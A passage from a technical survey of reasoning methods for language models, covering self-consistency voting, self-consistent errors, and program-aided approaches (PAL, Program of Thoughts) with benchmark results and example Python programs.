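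If none of the 280 comparisons reflected a real effect, about 14 would still pass the usual 5% threshold by chance. To account for this, the Holm–Bonferroni correction requires the lowest p-value to be below 0.05/280, or about 0.0002, before any result counts as a success. Only five of the 280 passed even the uncorrected threshold, and the lowest p-value was 0.016, so none survived the correction.

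The weighted and plain votes returned the same answer in 98.5% of cases. In the remaining thousand or so, the weighted vote was right 56.3% of the time. The experiment rules out a large benefit from weighting but not a small one, because the votes disagreed so rarely. In the combined method for Qwen3-8B, a high probability for the answer counted as a sign of correctness with reasoning off but as a sign of error with reasoning on.

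A signal that takes more computation has worked better. In *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency*, Iwase, Ichihara and colleagues (2026) cut each chain after three quarters of its tokens and had the model write the rest again. Answers that recurred received more weight than answers that changed. They tested five reasoning models on four sets of mathematics and science problems, and in all 20 combinations correct answers recurred more often than wrong ones. For OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B on a student competition from February 2026, 88% of correct answers recurred, compared with 48% of wrong ones.

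A case with only two possible answers shows how this can overturn a plain majority. When a chain's answer changes on the second attempt, each answer gets the same small weight, so these chains cancel out. Let π be the share of chains that are right, and let r_C and r_W be the rates at which right and wrong answers come back. With many chains, the right answer wins if

π × r_C > (1 − π) × r_W, or equivalently π > r_W / (r_C + r_W)

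With rates of 0.88 and 0.48, the right answer needs about 35% of the chains to win the weighted vote, instead of more than half. Across the 20 combinations, the weighted vote matched the best accuracy of the plain vote with a median of 4.6 times fewer tokens.

This is consistent with Althoubi's result, because Althoubi's signals all came from the original eight chains, whereas Iwase and colleagues run a new test on each chain. They also found the signals that take little compute close to useless on many of the hardest problems. But if a chain misreads a number in its first three quarters, the new test can miss the error, because the second attempt starts from the same misreading and may well reach the same wrong answer.

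### Questions on which voting lowers accuracy

Average accuracy can hide how voting affects individual questions. In *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, Bahuguna (2026) sampled 64 chains for each GPQA Diamond question from two small models without a reasoning mode, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B, and compared the chance that a single chain is right with the chance that a vote among 64 is. Voting lowered the chance of a correct answer on 56.6% of the questions for Qwen and 65.7% for Llama. Bahuguna fixed predictions after looking at 47 questions, and the other 151 confirmed them.

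Overall accuracy nevertheless rose, from 34.2% to 36.9% for Qwen and from 27.3% to 31.3% for Llama. A hypothetical ten-question test shows how voting can raise overall accuracy while lowering the chance of success on most questions. On six questions, each chain has a 20% chance of being right, and most of the wrong chains give the same answer. On the other four, each chain has a 60% chance of being right. A single chain scores 36% on average. A vote among very many chains gets the six hard questions wrong and the other four right, so it scores 40%.

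The headline percentages count a fall of any size, and the falls are mostly on questions that the model would probably have got wrong anyway. Voting is still the better choice for maximizing the total score, but on a single hard question it is more likely than not to reduce the chance of a correct answer, at least with models this weak. Llama's results are less informative than Qwen's, because random guessing would already score 25%.

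Bahuguna then asked whether agreement among chains could show which questions to leave out of the vote. A rule that knew the right answers and chose the best number of chains for each question would gain perhaps 10 to 12 points over a single chain for Qwen. A practical rule based on agreement sampled eight chains, accepted their answer if at least 75% agreed and otherwise took a vote among 64. It scored 36.8% for Qwen and 31.2% for Llama, in both cases 0.1 points below always voting among 64. It saved computation by using about 40 chains per question for Qwen and 46 for Llama.

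| Agreement among the chains | Qwen2.5-7B: winning answer right | Llama-3-8B: winning answer right |
|---|---|---|
| 25% to 50% | 33.9% | 30.4% |
| 50% to 75% | 27.7% | 33.3% |
| 75% to 100% | 52.5% | 28.6% |

To skip the harmful votes, a rule would have to recognise when the leading answer is wrong, but agreement measures only how far that answer leads. For Llama, answers with the highest agreement were no more accurate than the rest. The rule's design also limited what it could achieve, because it returned the winner among either eight or 64 chains, usually the same answer, and never fell back on a single chain.

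Bahuguna calls the failure of agreement an open problem. Althoubi proposes that concentrated errors cause it, but Bahuguna's models have no reasoning mode, so reasoning cannot be the whole explanation.

Bahuguna also measured how certain the model was when it wrote the letter of its answer. In chains that disagreed with the majority, Qwen typically gave its chosen letter odds of at least 780 million to one over the nearest alternative. The reasoning had apparently determined the answer by that point, and the model looked as certain in these chains as in the others. Among chains for the same question, certainty did not detectably distinguish right answers from wrong ones, which helps explain why weighted votes rarely change the result.

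Agreement is more informative on other tests. In Althoubi's Qwen3 data on MATH-500, a randomly chosen right answer had higher agreement than a randomly chosen wrong one 92 to 96% of the time, where 50% would mean that agreement gave no information. On GPQA Diamond, the figure was between 61% and 80% for the eight set-ups.

Lucky guesses explain part of that shortfall. If a model has overall accuracy a, and either knows an answer or guesses with a chance c of being right, then the share of questions it knows is (a − c)/(1 − c). Gemma-3-12B scored 38.6% on the GPQA Diamond questions for which it gave a usable answer, so by this estimate it knew about 18% of the answers and guessed more than half of those it got right. A signal from the model's own output cannot distinguish lucky guesses from unlucky ones, so even the best possible signal would have reached only about 74% for this model, compared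 with the 61% that agreement achieved.

### The same wrong answer every time

In the extreme case, every chain gives the same wrong answer. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, call this a self-consistent error. They took the answer from greedy decoding, drew 15 more at a temperature of 0.5 and counted an error as self-consistent if all 16 answers meant the same thing. As models grew from 1 billion to 72 billion parameters across two families, errors that varied between samples became much rarer, but on a set of science questions the number of self-consistent errors stayed level or rose slightly.

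Methods that look for disagreement among sampled answers cannot find self-consistent errors. Semantic entropy, one such method, groups the answers by meaning and measures how widely they spread. For Llama-3.1-8B on the science questions, it ranked a right answer above a varying error 88% of the time, but above a self-consistent error only 46% of the time, slightly worse than chance. Tan and colleagues did better by adding a second language model and training a classifier on its internal state as it processed the answer. Their tests use factual questions, so they do not measure how often chains of calculation fail in this way.

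Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, reports results for OpenAI's gpt-4.1 on GPQA Diamond, with 50 answers per question. For 77% of the questions, at least 80% of the answers agreed, but the agreed answer was wrong for 48% of those questions. Across three gpt-4.1 models and two benchmarks, the rank correlation between agreement and a correct vote ranged from 0.20 to 0.59, so higher agreement was only loosely associated with higher accuracy.

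The 48% figure has several weaknesses. The data come from 53 participants in a graduate computer science course, who wrote their own prompts, and nobody recorded the exact model versions. Some of GPQA's reference answers may also be wrong. Ding later repeated the comparison on 48 questions and recorded the model versions. Again, gpt-4.1's answers agreed with each other more than those of the smaller gpt-4.1-mini without being more accurate, but the sample was too small to confirm that agreement was a less reliable sign of a correct answer for gpt-4.1.

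The prompts for gpt-4.1 did not ask for a chain of thought, which matters even more for self-consistency. When the participants asked gpt-4.1-mini for one, the error rate among its high-agreement answers fell from 39% to 28%. Some of the agreement also depended on the order of the options. When Ding shuffled the options on 48 questions, gpt-4.1-mini's accuracy fell from 50% to 29%, though with wide margins of error.

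Stronger models show the same pattern at a much lower error rate. Zhang, Gondara and Novikova (2026), in *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong*, tested GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 on financial questions. They altered each question in ten ways, for example by rewording it or reordering the options, instead of only resampling, and checked whether the answer stayed the same. Of the wrong answers, 60% had a consistency score of at least 0.8, and 78% of those were identical in every version.

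Zhang and colleagues' counts imply that consistent answers are wrong less often than inconsistent ones, about 6% of the time compared with 34%. Most errors are still among the consistent answers because about 90% of all answers are consistent. Keeping only those answers would cut the error rate by a third, from about 9% to 6%, but further sampling is unlikely to expose the errors that remain.

*MortarBench* (2026) reports similar evidence from a test of AI agents that handle mortgage applications. The test includes two sets of documents for each question. A Gemini model was 10.7 times as likely to make an error on one set if it had made an error on the other, and GPT-5.5 was 6.8 times as likely. *MortarBench* attributes most errors to stable false beliefs. However, these ratios would also rise if some questions were harder than others, so they do not prove that a model repeated the same mistake.

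Asking a different model helps only if its errors differ. In Tan and colleagues' data, the larger Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error in only 9.6% of the cases where Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error. GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 were both consistently wrong on 159 of 4,264 shared items, 3.5 times as many as independent errors would produce. The tasks differ too much to compare these results directly, but agreement between two leading models is clearly weaker evidence than agreement between two independent judgements would be.

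### Where more chains still help

Voting still brings large gains on difficult mathematics, even for reasoning models. Iwase and colleagues sampled up to 128 chains per problem and measured the level at which plain voting stops improving. FrontierScience-Olympiad is a set of hard science problems, and HMMT here refers to the February 2026 student competition.

| Model | Test | Single chain | Plain vote at its plateau |
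|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | FrontierScience-Olympiad | 33.8% | 50.0% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | HMMT | 58.9% | 76.0% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | AIME 2025 | 78.9% | 90.0% |
| Nemotron3-30B | HMMT | 70.8% | 81.0% |
| Nemotron3-30B | AIME 2025 | 90.2% | 96.7% |
| Ministral3-14B | HMMT | 27.0% | 46.3% |
| Ministral3-14B | AIME 2025 | 34.5% | 57.6% |

GPT-OSS-120B's 17-point gain on HMMT is almost as large as the 2022 gain that made self-consistency famous. Ministral gained 19 points on HMMT even though a single chain was usually wrong. The answer format probably explains much of the contrast with GPQA Diamond. In Althoubi's data, two wrong answers to an AIME problem matched at most 26% of the time, but on GPQA Diamond, which has only three wrong options per question, they matched 61 to 77% of the time.

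*OMIBench* (2026), a test of olympiad problems that involve several images, also found steady gains. Each doubling of the number of chains, up to 16, added roughly the same amount to the score. Gains ended sooner on MATH-500, where the small model Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite already solves nearly every problem. Loo found that its score stopped improving at about 10 chains and fell slightly beyond 15, though on only 250 questions.

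Studies disagree about whether several short chains or one long chain works better for the same number of tokens. *Does Thinking More always Help?* (2025) compared parallel chains with a single chain extended by repeatedly prompting the model to wait and think more. Extending the chain sometimes lowered accuracy, while voting among parallel chains maintained or improved it, in one case by 10.1% over normal reasoning.

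*The Sequential Edge* (2025) reports the opposite. With models of 20 to 235 billion parameters, refining an answer step by step beat parallel voting in 43 of 45 configurations. The largest gap was on AIME 2025, where Qwen3-235B scored 76.7% with refinement and 30.0% with voting. The voting score is suspiciously low, since in Althoubi's experiment the much smaller Qwen3-32B got 76% of its single answers to AIME problems right with reasoning on and 23% with it off. The parallel chains may have been too short for the model to finish its reasoning. If so, the comparison is weak evidence about voting among complete chains.

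The evidence for using a longer chain of thought instead of voting is stronger for long tasks with many dependent steps. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) compared a chain of thought with a vote among answers produced without one, giving Gemma 3 the same number of tokens for each. Voting did only slightly better than a single answer and much worse than the chain of thought.

*Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026) offers a theoretical model that makes sense of the disagreement. Voting among many chains still fails on questions where more than half of them tend to go wrong together, while a longer chain has an error rate that further thinking does not remove. With enough computation, voting is more accurate if the share of questions with these common failures is below the longer chain's remaining error rate. For example, if the longer chain still fails on 8% of questions, voting is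 better when the chains share a failure on 5% of questions and worse when they share one on 12%. Neither rate is fixed, so the better choice can change with the model and the task.

Voting often fails to choose a correct answer that is already among the samples, as in Bay and Yearick's GSM8K data. *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (2026) tested Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3.2 on coding and tool use. Voting was the best selection method when there were few attempts, but its gains shrank at 8 and 16 attempts, while the share of tasks with at least one correct attempt kept rising.

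One remedy, tested in *HeavySkill* (2026), is to have a model read the parallel chains for a question and work out its own answer instead of counting theirs. This scored higher than the plain vote and recovered some right answers that fewer than half of 16 chains had reached. When more than half of the chains were right, the model kept the right answer more than 98% of the time. The scores cover only final answers, so they do not show whether the model noticed faulty steps.

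## PAL: handing the calculation to a Python interpreter

Voting can correct a model's calculation errors only if they differ from chain to chain. PAL prevents these errors by having the model write a program, which a Python interpreter runs. Gao and colleagues tested PAL mainly with Codex (code-davinci-002), an OpenAI model trained on code and ordinary text. Codex solved 72.0% of GSM8K problems when it wrote one program per question, compared with 65.6% when it wrote one chain of reasoning in words.

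### Prompts made of questions and code

Each worked example in a PAL prompt consists of a question and a program. Unlike the examples in a chain-of-thought prompt, it omits the final answer, because the interpreter computes it. In one example, Olivia has $23 and buys five bagels for $3 each, and the question is how much money she has left. The program assigns 23, 5 and 3 to the variables money_initial, bagels and bagel_cost. It then sets money_spent to bagels times bagel_cost and subtracts it from money_initial to get the answer. Neither the intermediate result, 15, nor the answer, 8, appears in the program.

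For the mathematical tests, Gao and colleagues rewrote the eight worked examples of Wei and colleagues as code, so that the choice of examples would not favour either method. PAL programs can also contain comments in ordinary language, which the interpreter skips, but the prompts for these tests omit them because they brought no further benefit in mathematics. The variable names always describe what they stand for. For example, a variable for the number of apples in a basket should have a name like num_apples_in_basket, which ties the number to a phrase in the question.

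For a new question, the model writes the whole program by greedy decoding. The interpreter then runs it once, and the result is the final answer. The model never receives that result, so it cannot revise the program if the number is absurd.

### Two programs for the duck problem

A correct PAL program for Janet's ducks could look like this:

```python
eggs_per_day = 16
eaten_eggs = 3
baked_eggs = 4
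price_per_egg = 2
eggs_sold = eggs_per_day - eaten_eggs - baked_eggs
answer = eggs_sold * price_per_egg
```

The interpreter returns 18. Now suppose the model leaves the baking out of the subtraction:

```python
eggs_per_day = 16
eaten_eggs = 3
baked_eggs = 4
price_per_egg = 2
eggs_sold = eggs_per_day - eaten_eggs
answer = eggs_sold * price_per_egg
```

This program returns 26 and, like the first, runs without errors. The variable eggs_sold now holds the number of eggs left after breakfast, but variable names don't affect the calculation.

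Python stops with an error message only when it cannot carry out an instruction, such as a division by zero or a reference to a misspelt, undefined name. A crash shows that the program is faulty, but basic PAL has no procedure for repairing it.

The second program sets baked_eggs to 4 but never uses the value, which is a clue to the error. Code-checking tools can flag unused variables, an advantage over a written chain of reasoning. But they would find nothing if the model had never mentioned the muffins, or if it had swapped the number of eggs eaten with the number baked.

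### Results on arithmetic, tables and counting

Gao and colleagues compared PAL with written chains and with prompts that ask only for the answer. All figures in the table are for Codex with one output per question.

| Test | Answer only | Chain | PAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 19.7% | 65.6% | 72.0% |
| SVAMP (short word problems) | 69.9% | 74.8% | 79.4% |
| MultiArith (arithmetic) | 44.0% | 95.9% | 99.2% |
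| Colored Objects (positions and colours) | 75.7% | 86.3% | 95.1% |
| Penguins (questions about a small table) | 71.1% | 79.2% | 93.3% |
| Date Understanding | 49.9% | 64.8% | 76.2% |
| Object Counting | 37.6% | 73.0% | 96.7% |
| Repeat Copy (repeating words as instructed) | 81.3% | 68.8% | 90.6% |

The gains on the last five tests are larger than on the word problems, though Repeat Copy has only 32 questions, so PAL's lead there amounts to seven answers. Many of these questions require the model to keep track of changes. In one from the Penguins test, someone deletes the penguin Bernard from the table and asks how many of the rest are under eight. The written chain mentions the deletion but still counts Bernard and answers two. The program removes him from a list, so he cannot be counted later. Programs also help with dates. One written chain correctly stated that February has 28 days but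 then gave 29 February 2017 as a date, which Python's calendar functions rule out.

One Object Counting question lists a chair, two potatoes, a cauliflower and other things, and asks for the number of vegetables. The model decides which items are vegetables and writes down their quantities, and the interpreter only adds them up. If the model included the chair, the sum would be wrong.

All these tasks are easy to express in code. Sprague, Ye and colleagues (2023) point out in *MuSR* that researchers often test tool-based methods on artificial questions like these, and that the methods have limited ability to deal with common sense. *MuSR* includes murder mysteries of roughly 1,000 words in which the murderer is the suspect with a means, a motive and an opportunity. A program could check those three conditions in one line, but the hard part is working out from the story whether each suspect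 meets them.

### GSM-Hard and its doubtful answers

About half of the numbers in GSM8K are whole numbers from 0 to 8. To test larger ones, Gao and colleagues replaced one number in each question with a random integer of up to seven digits and called the result GSM-Hard. Codex's accuracy with written chains fell to 23.1%, while PAL's fell only to 61.2%. These figures come from the paper's main table. Its text gives 20.1% and 61.5%, but the gap is about 40 points either way.

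The chains could have failed because of the arithmetic or because the large numbers confused the model about what to do. Gao and colleagues compared 25 pairs of chains for the original and altered questions and found nearly identical reasoning in 16, so they mainly blame the arithmetic. For example, one chain correctly sets out to take 95% of $3,921,772.0722 but gets a result almost $5,000 too high. Their count is somewhat generous, because in one pair they mark as identical, about discounted contact lenses, only the second chain applies the discount. Using large numbers in the worked examples raised the score by just half a point.

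GSM-Hard also needed new correct answers, and working out all 1,319 by hand would have been laborious. For the 71% of questions that PAL had already solved, Gao and colleagues put the new number into the program and ran it again. For the others, they sampled more programs until one gave the GSM8K answer, except for the last 50 questions, whose answers they wrote by hand. They assumed that a program that gave the right answer was correct. They acknowledged that this might not always hold, checked 25 programs and found no faults. But if 11% of all the programs had been faulty, a random sample of 25 would have had about a 5% chance of including no faulty ones.

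The presumption can fail. Suppose a question asks how many apples are in 2 bags of 2, and the program adds the numbers instead of multiplying them. It still returns the correct answer, 4. If the number of bags is changed to 1,000,000, the correct answer is 2,000,000, but the program returns 1,000,002, which becomes the reference answer. Some GSM8K answers were also wrong to begin with. *KisMATH* (2025) found 11 wrong answers and 9 ambiguous questions among 1,000 test items. Where an answer was wrong, a program had to match it to pass the filter.

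Replacing the numbers introduced further errors. In one GSM-Hard item, James runs 1,793,815 sprints 1,793,815 times a week, where both numbers were originally 3. The program uses the new number of sprints but still multiplies by 3 for the times per week. In another item, the number that replaced the 50 in a $50 total also replaced the "50" in $1.50, so an apple costs $1.3299286.

*MARIO* (Liao, Luo and colleagues, 2024) prints an item with a more revealing fault. Three friends have caught 780,786 Pokémon in total, and the question is how many one of them, Stan, has caught. The reference answer is 147, as in the original question, where the total was 339. The program sets the total to the new number, but its last formula still contains 339 because Codex had done the algebra itself and typed the number in. Earlier lines, such as "9 * stan == 4 * 339 - 33", look like equations, but Python only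 compares the two sides and discards the result. In the original question, this program reached the right answer even though several of its lines had no effect.

With the new total, Stan would have caught 347,012 and a third Pokémon, so the question has no sensible answer. Other items have the same problem. In one, a farmer has 3,016,226 chickens and cows with only 70 legs in total, and the reference answer of 6,032,417 chickens implies −3,016,191 cows.

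Chen, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *An Empirical Study of Data Ability Boundary in LLMs' Math Reasoning*, tried to measure how much such faults matter. Their model, which also writes programs, solved 70.3% of GSM8K but only 54.8% of GSM-Hard. Its GSM-Hard score rose to 63.3% when they accepted the raw result of its calculation, such as a negative or fractional number of objects, instead of a rounded or positive one. They then checked the first 50 questions the model had got wrong and found that 25 had incorrect reference answers. If half of the remaining failures (36.7% of questions) have the same cause, about 18% of all reference answers are wrong. This estimate is rough because the sample is small, but it is large enough to account for the rest of the model's drop in accuracy.

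The wrong reference answers probably favour PAL, since programs written by Codex produced most of them. If Codex again adds where it should multiply, its program's output matches the wrong reference answer, while a correct chain of thought is marked wrong. But these errors cannot explain all of PAL's lead. If 18% of the reference answers are wrong and Codex's chains were right on all of those questions, correcting the answers would raise the chains' score from 23.1% to about 41%, still 20 points below PAL's reported score.

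Liao and colleagues advise against using GSM-Hard until someone fixes its errors. Later work with altered questions has been more careful. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic*, a test of 2026 models, added an irrelevant number to each question, discarded malformed questions, and had two models check whether the added number was irrelevant.

### Where the gain comes from

PAL differs from a written chain in that the model writes code instead of sentences and the interpreter does the arithmetic. Gao and colleagues varied parts of the method to separate the effects of these two changes on GSM8K.

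| Variant | GSM8K |
|---|---|
| Answer only | 19.7% |
| Program, with the model working out the result itself | 23.2% |
| One-line program, run by the interpreter | 47.8% |
| Written chain | 65.6% |
| PAL | 72.0% |

In the second variant, the worked examples included the final answer after the program, and the model had to produce the result without an interpreter. Accuracy fell to 23.2%. Gao and colleagues conclude that language models can plan a solution well but cannot carry it out. The comparison exaggerates this weakness, because the same model solved 65.6% of the questions when it did its own arithmetic in written chains, where it could build on each result it had written, such as 5 × 3 = 15. The line for money_spent in the bagel program contains no number, so the model has to do all the calculations at once when it writes the answer. A fairer test would have let it write the value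 after each line.

More recent models still make mistakes when they simulate code. *Demystifying Errors in LLM Reasoning Traces* (2025) describes a case in which Gemini miscalculated in the third pass through a loop. Another case involves a loop that is meant to count down from −11 and stop at 0, but never runs because it starts below its stopping point.

The one-line programs are the clearest evidence that the interpreter is not the only source of PAL's gain. For a problem about Shawn, who has five toys and gets two from each parent, a normal PAL program names every quantity and adds them in stages. The one-line version returns 5 + 2 + 2. The interpreter calculates both without error, so the fall in accuracy from 72.0% to 47.8% must come from worse programs. Writing out the steps evidently helps the model choose the right calculation, as it does in a chain of thought. One-line programs still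 score 28 points higher than asking for the answer alone in Gao and colleagues' table, although their text says the programs do no better.

Variable names also affect only how the model writes the program. In a separate run, replacing them with single letters in the examples lowered accuracy from 71.8% to 59.0%, below the 63.1% for written reasoning chains. Adding comments that explained each letter raised it to 69.0%.

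Wei and colleagues had earlier used a calculator to correct the equations in finished chains of thought, which raised Codex's GSM8K score by 2.3 points. PAL's gain was 6.4 points. Correcting the arithmetic therefore seems to account for only about a third of PAL's advantage on small numbers, and writing the solution as code for much of the rest. Exact arithmetic matters far more on the larger numbers in GSM-Hard.

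### Stronger models and votes among programs

PAL depends on a model that can write code. The table gives GSM8K scores for successive OpenAI models. The first three rows come from Gao and colleagues, and the last two come from *Automatic Model Selection with Large Language Models for Reasoning* (Zhao, Xie and colleagues, 2023).

| Model | Chain | PAL | PAL's lead in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| text-davinci-001 | 26.5% | 8.6% | −17.9 |
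| text-davinci-002 | 46.9% | 65.8% | +18.9 |
| text-davinci-003 | 65.3% | 69.8% | +4.5 |
| ChatGPT (gpt-3.5-turbo) | 80.8% | 79.2% | −1.6 |
| GPT-4 | 94.6% | 94.0% | −0.6 |

The oldest model wrote such poor code that PAL cut its score by two thirds. PAL's lead was largest with the next model and had disappeared by 2023. A likely reason is that newer models make few mistakes with the small numbers in GSM8K, so the interpreter has little to correct.

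Voting also narrows PAL's lead. With 40 samples per question, Codex reached 80.4% with programs and 78.0% with chains, so the gap shrank from 6.4 to 2.4 points. The two methods probably remove many of the same errors. An interpreter prevents calculation slips, and a vote can discard them because the wrong answers they produce tend to be scattered. If voting and execution removed entirely different errors, the gap should have stayed closer to its original size. The gap narrowed partly because PAL had fewer errors left to remove, but voting also removed a smaller share of them (30%, compared with 36% for chains). Even with 40 exactly calculated programs per question, PAL still got almost a fifth of the questions wrong.

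With ChatGPT, voting widened PAL's small deficit against chain-of-thought prompting. Zhao and colleagues found that voting over 15 samples raised accuracy from 80.8% to 87.4% for chains of thought, but only from 79.2% to 82.4% for programs. Using 80 samples added less than one point for either. Voting probably helped programs less because the errors left after exact calculation are misreadings and wrong procedures, which recur from one program to the next. Sampling temperature does not explain the difference, since it was higher for programs (0.8) than for chains of thought (0.5).

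Coding agents, which edit software on their own, can make such errors repeatedly. *Confident and Wrong* (2026) examined tasks on which an agent repeatedly produced a wrong fix without any sign of failure. The five wrong fixes for a task were nearly identical, which suggests that the agent misread the task the same way each time. Different models also often failed on the same tasks. Of the tasks on which either GPT-5 or Llama 4 failed in this way, both failed on about half.

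### Running the code piece by piece

Gao and colleagues mention that an interpreter could run each part of a program as soon as the model writes it, so the model could read the result before continuing. For simplicity, they ran the whole program once at the end. Recent models with built-in interpreters commonly run code piece by piece.

In *MARIO*, an early example from 2024, Liao and colleagues trained models to alternate between explanations and short pieces of code, with each output added to the text. On the Pokémon question, their model got a fraction, ran another line of code to check whether it was a whole number, and did not give an answer. On the farm question, it wrote that a number of animals cannot be negative. A standard PAL program would have returned its result in both cases, because PAL has no further step after the program runs.

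The model still made mistakes after it flagged a problem. In the farm example, it swapped the two animals in the code's output and reported a negative number of chickens instead of cows. Refusing to answer also lowered its score on GSM-Hard, where the impossible value is the reference answer. The 7B version scored 50.0%, compared with 56.0% for ToRA-Code, a similar model that relied more on code alone.

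Feedback helps most when an intermediate result is impossible. If the interpreter stopped halfway through the faulty duck program, it would give the model 13 as the number of eggs Janet has to sell. Because 13 is plausible, only rereading the question would show that it should be 9.

### Which errors get through

Gao and colleagues describe the interpreter as "correct by construction, given the right program." This is true apart from small technicalities, which matter far less than the condition that the program be right. One such technicality is that Python stores most decimal fractions as approximations, so 0.29 × 100 comes out slightly below 29, and a program that then drops the decimals returns 28.

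Zhao and colleagues studied 100 GSM8K questions on which ChatGPT's chain and program gave different answers, half with the chain right and half with the program right. The programs avoided calculation errors. One chain multiplied 194 by 490 and got 94,860 instead of 95,060, which made the cost of repaving a street $200 too low. The programs were also better at breaking a problem into parts. In a question about a cleaning business with eight clients, a chain multiplied the clients by the $5 price of a pack of cloths, called the result 40 packs, and then multiplied by $5 again. The program had a variable called cloths_cost and used the price only once. A calculator would not have corrected that chain, so the benefit here came from naming the quantities.

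The chains were better at understanding the wording and at reasoning backwards from a known result. The following programs all run without an error message, and their outputs follow from the code.

| Question | What the program does | Output | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two pairs of heels cost $33 and twice as much. Together they cost $5 less than a pair of boots. How much are the boots? | Subtracts 5 from 99 instead of adding it | $94 | $104 |
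| Seth is twice as old as Brooke. In 2 years their ages will add up to 28. How old is Seth? | Treats "twice as old" as an age difference of 4 years | 14 | 16 |
| A foot-long sandwich costs $40 and a six-inch one thrice as much. What do both cost? | Divides 40 by 3 instead of multiplying | $53.33 | $160 |

In the sandwich question, the model may have used the usual relation between size and price instead of the one stated. In the program for Seth, a comment correctly says that he is twice as old as Brooke, but the line of code next to it contradicts this. The interpreter ignores comments, so the contradiction doesn't affect the run.

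Because Zhao and colleagues selected only questions on which the two methods disagreed, their sample does not show how common each type of error is. It also leaves out cases in which the chain and the program made the same mistake. The paper on Program of Thoughts, a very similar method that appeared shortly after PAL, counts the errors in wrong programs directly. The 2026 survey *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* recommends combining execution with a separate validation step, since errors in translating a question into code otherwise go unchecked.

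Recent error counts suggest that an interpreter addresses a fairly small share of the mistakes in model solutions. *Detection Is Not Enough* (2026) sorted 1,068 failed first attempts by type. The plan was wrong but the arithmetic sound in 23.8%, the model had misread the question in 23.7%, and the plan was good but the calculation wrong in only 12.7%. The boundaries between these types are uncertain because the automatic classifier recognised fewer than half of the misreadings and calculation errors. *Improving Mathematical Reasoning Capabilities in Large Language Models* (2026) found a similar pattern using different categories, with 230 errors of logic, 185 of understanding (69 of which involved misread figures, tables or graphs) and 135 in arithmetic or algebra. Only 61 of those 135 were wrong numerical calculations, the kind that PAL was designed to prevent.

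## Program of Thoughts: equations, tables and financial questions

Gao and colleagues tested PAL mostly on short questions that state every number in a sentence or two. Program of Thoughts (PoT) applies the same idea to algebra and to company accounts, where the model first has to find the right numbers in a table. Chen and colleagues read 198 of PoT's wrong answers to financial questions. In almost all of them, the program took a wrong number from the document, combined the numbers by the wrong procedure, or did both.

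### Arithmetic, equations and repetition

Chen and colleagues give three reasons why a language model should not do its own calculations. It makes arithmetic mistakes, especially with large numbers. It cannot solve complex expressions such as polynomial equations. It is inefficient at repeating a step many times, because it has to write out every repetition.

Chen and colleagues' example of repetition is finding the 50th number in the Fibonacci sequence, which starts with 0 and 1 and continues with the sum of the previous two numbers. The reasoning chain in their illustration runs for about a thousand tokens and ends in 32,432,268,459, more than four times the correct 7,778,742,049. For tasks like this, they estimate that if each addition is 90% reliable, 50 additions will all be correct less than 1% of the time. A program can do the same calculation with a short loop, however long the sequence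 is.

Equations need an extra tool, because ordinary Python can calculate only with variables that already have a value. PoT programs therefore use SymPy, a Python library for algebra that can treat a quantity as unknown and solve for it. In the paper's main example, someone deposits $20,000 for three years, and compound interest would bring in $1,000 more than simple interest. The question is the annual interest rate. A program adapted from one of the paper's worked examples could look like this:

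```python
interest_rate = Symbol('interest_rate', positive=True)
amount = 20000
total_simple = amount * (1 + 3 * interest_rate)
total_compound = amount * (1 + interest_rate) ** 3
solution = solve_it(total_compound - total_simple - 1000, interest_rate)
ans = solution[interest_rate]
```

If x is the rate, the deposit grows to 20,000(1 + x)³ with compound interest and to 20,000 + 60,000x with simple interest. The difference has to be 1,000:

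20,000(1 + x)³ − 20,000 − 60,000x = 1,000

Multiplying out the cube and cancelling leaves 60,000x² + 20,000x³ = 1,000, or x³ + 3x² = 0.05. The positive solution is x ≈ 0.126, or about 12.6%. The program excludes the two negative solutions by declaring the rate positive.

A model could instead write the whole equation in one line. Chen and colleagues argue that this is harder, and their own one-line version mistakenly has 2000 where the second 20000 should be. With 2000, the equation has no positive solution, so running it would at least show that something was wrong, but most wrong values can't be detected this way.

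### Prompts without examples and answers in two stages

The standard PoT prompt contains four to eight questions with their programs. Chen and colleagues also tried a zero-shot version, which tells the model to write Python code but gives no examples. The model then tended to write its reasoning in comments, the lines starting with "#" that Python skips, so the interpreter had little or nothing to run.

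To discourage this, they subtracted 2 from the model's score for the "#" token before each draw. This multiplies the token's odds by e⁻², or about 0.14, so a probability of 50% drops to 12%. The model can still write a comment when the original score for "#" is high enough. With this change, Codex solved 57.0% of GSM8K without examples, compared with 40.5% for zero-shot chains from GPT-3. Averaged over five sets of word problems, the scores were 66.1% and 53.7%. Part of this lead may come from the difference between the models.

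Some questions need further reasoning after the program has calculated a number. In one from the algebra test AQuA, two trains set off towards each other and the options are clock times. The program returns 2.05, the number of hours after 11 a.m. at which they meet. For such questions, the worked examples show the model how to end its output with "keep prompting". The software then adds the program's result to the question, and the model finishes with ordinary chain-of-thought reasoning. In the train question, it has to convert 2.05 hours to 2 hours and 3 minutes and answer 1:03 p.m.

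Unlike basic PAL, this form gives the result back to the model, but only to complete the answer, not to revise the program. The model does this last step in text, so it could misread 2.05 hours as 2 hours and 5 minutes, an error the interpreter cannot prevent. Chen and colleagues needed the second stage only for AQuA.

### Results on word problems and company accounts

The main experiments used Codex, as Gao and colleagues did for PAL. Among the test sets, FinQA and TAT-QA contain questions about financial tables and text, and ConvFinQA contains similar questions spread over several turns of a conversation. TabMWP contains word problems that come with a table. Each vote is over 40 samples.

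| Test | Chain | PoT | Vote among chains | Vote among PoT programs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 63.1% | 71.6% | 78.0% | 80.0% |
| AQuA | 45.3% | 54.1% | 52.0% | 58.6% |
| SVAMP | 76.4% | 85.2% | 86.8% | 89.1% |
| TabMWP | 65.2% | 73.2% | 75.4% | 81.8% |
| FinQA | 40.4% | 64.5% | 44.4% | 68.1% |
| ConvFinQA | 45.6% | 64.6% | 47.9% | 67.3% |
| TAT-QA | 61.4% | 69.0% | 63.2% | 70.2% |

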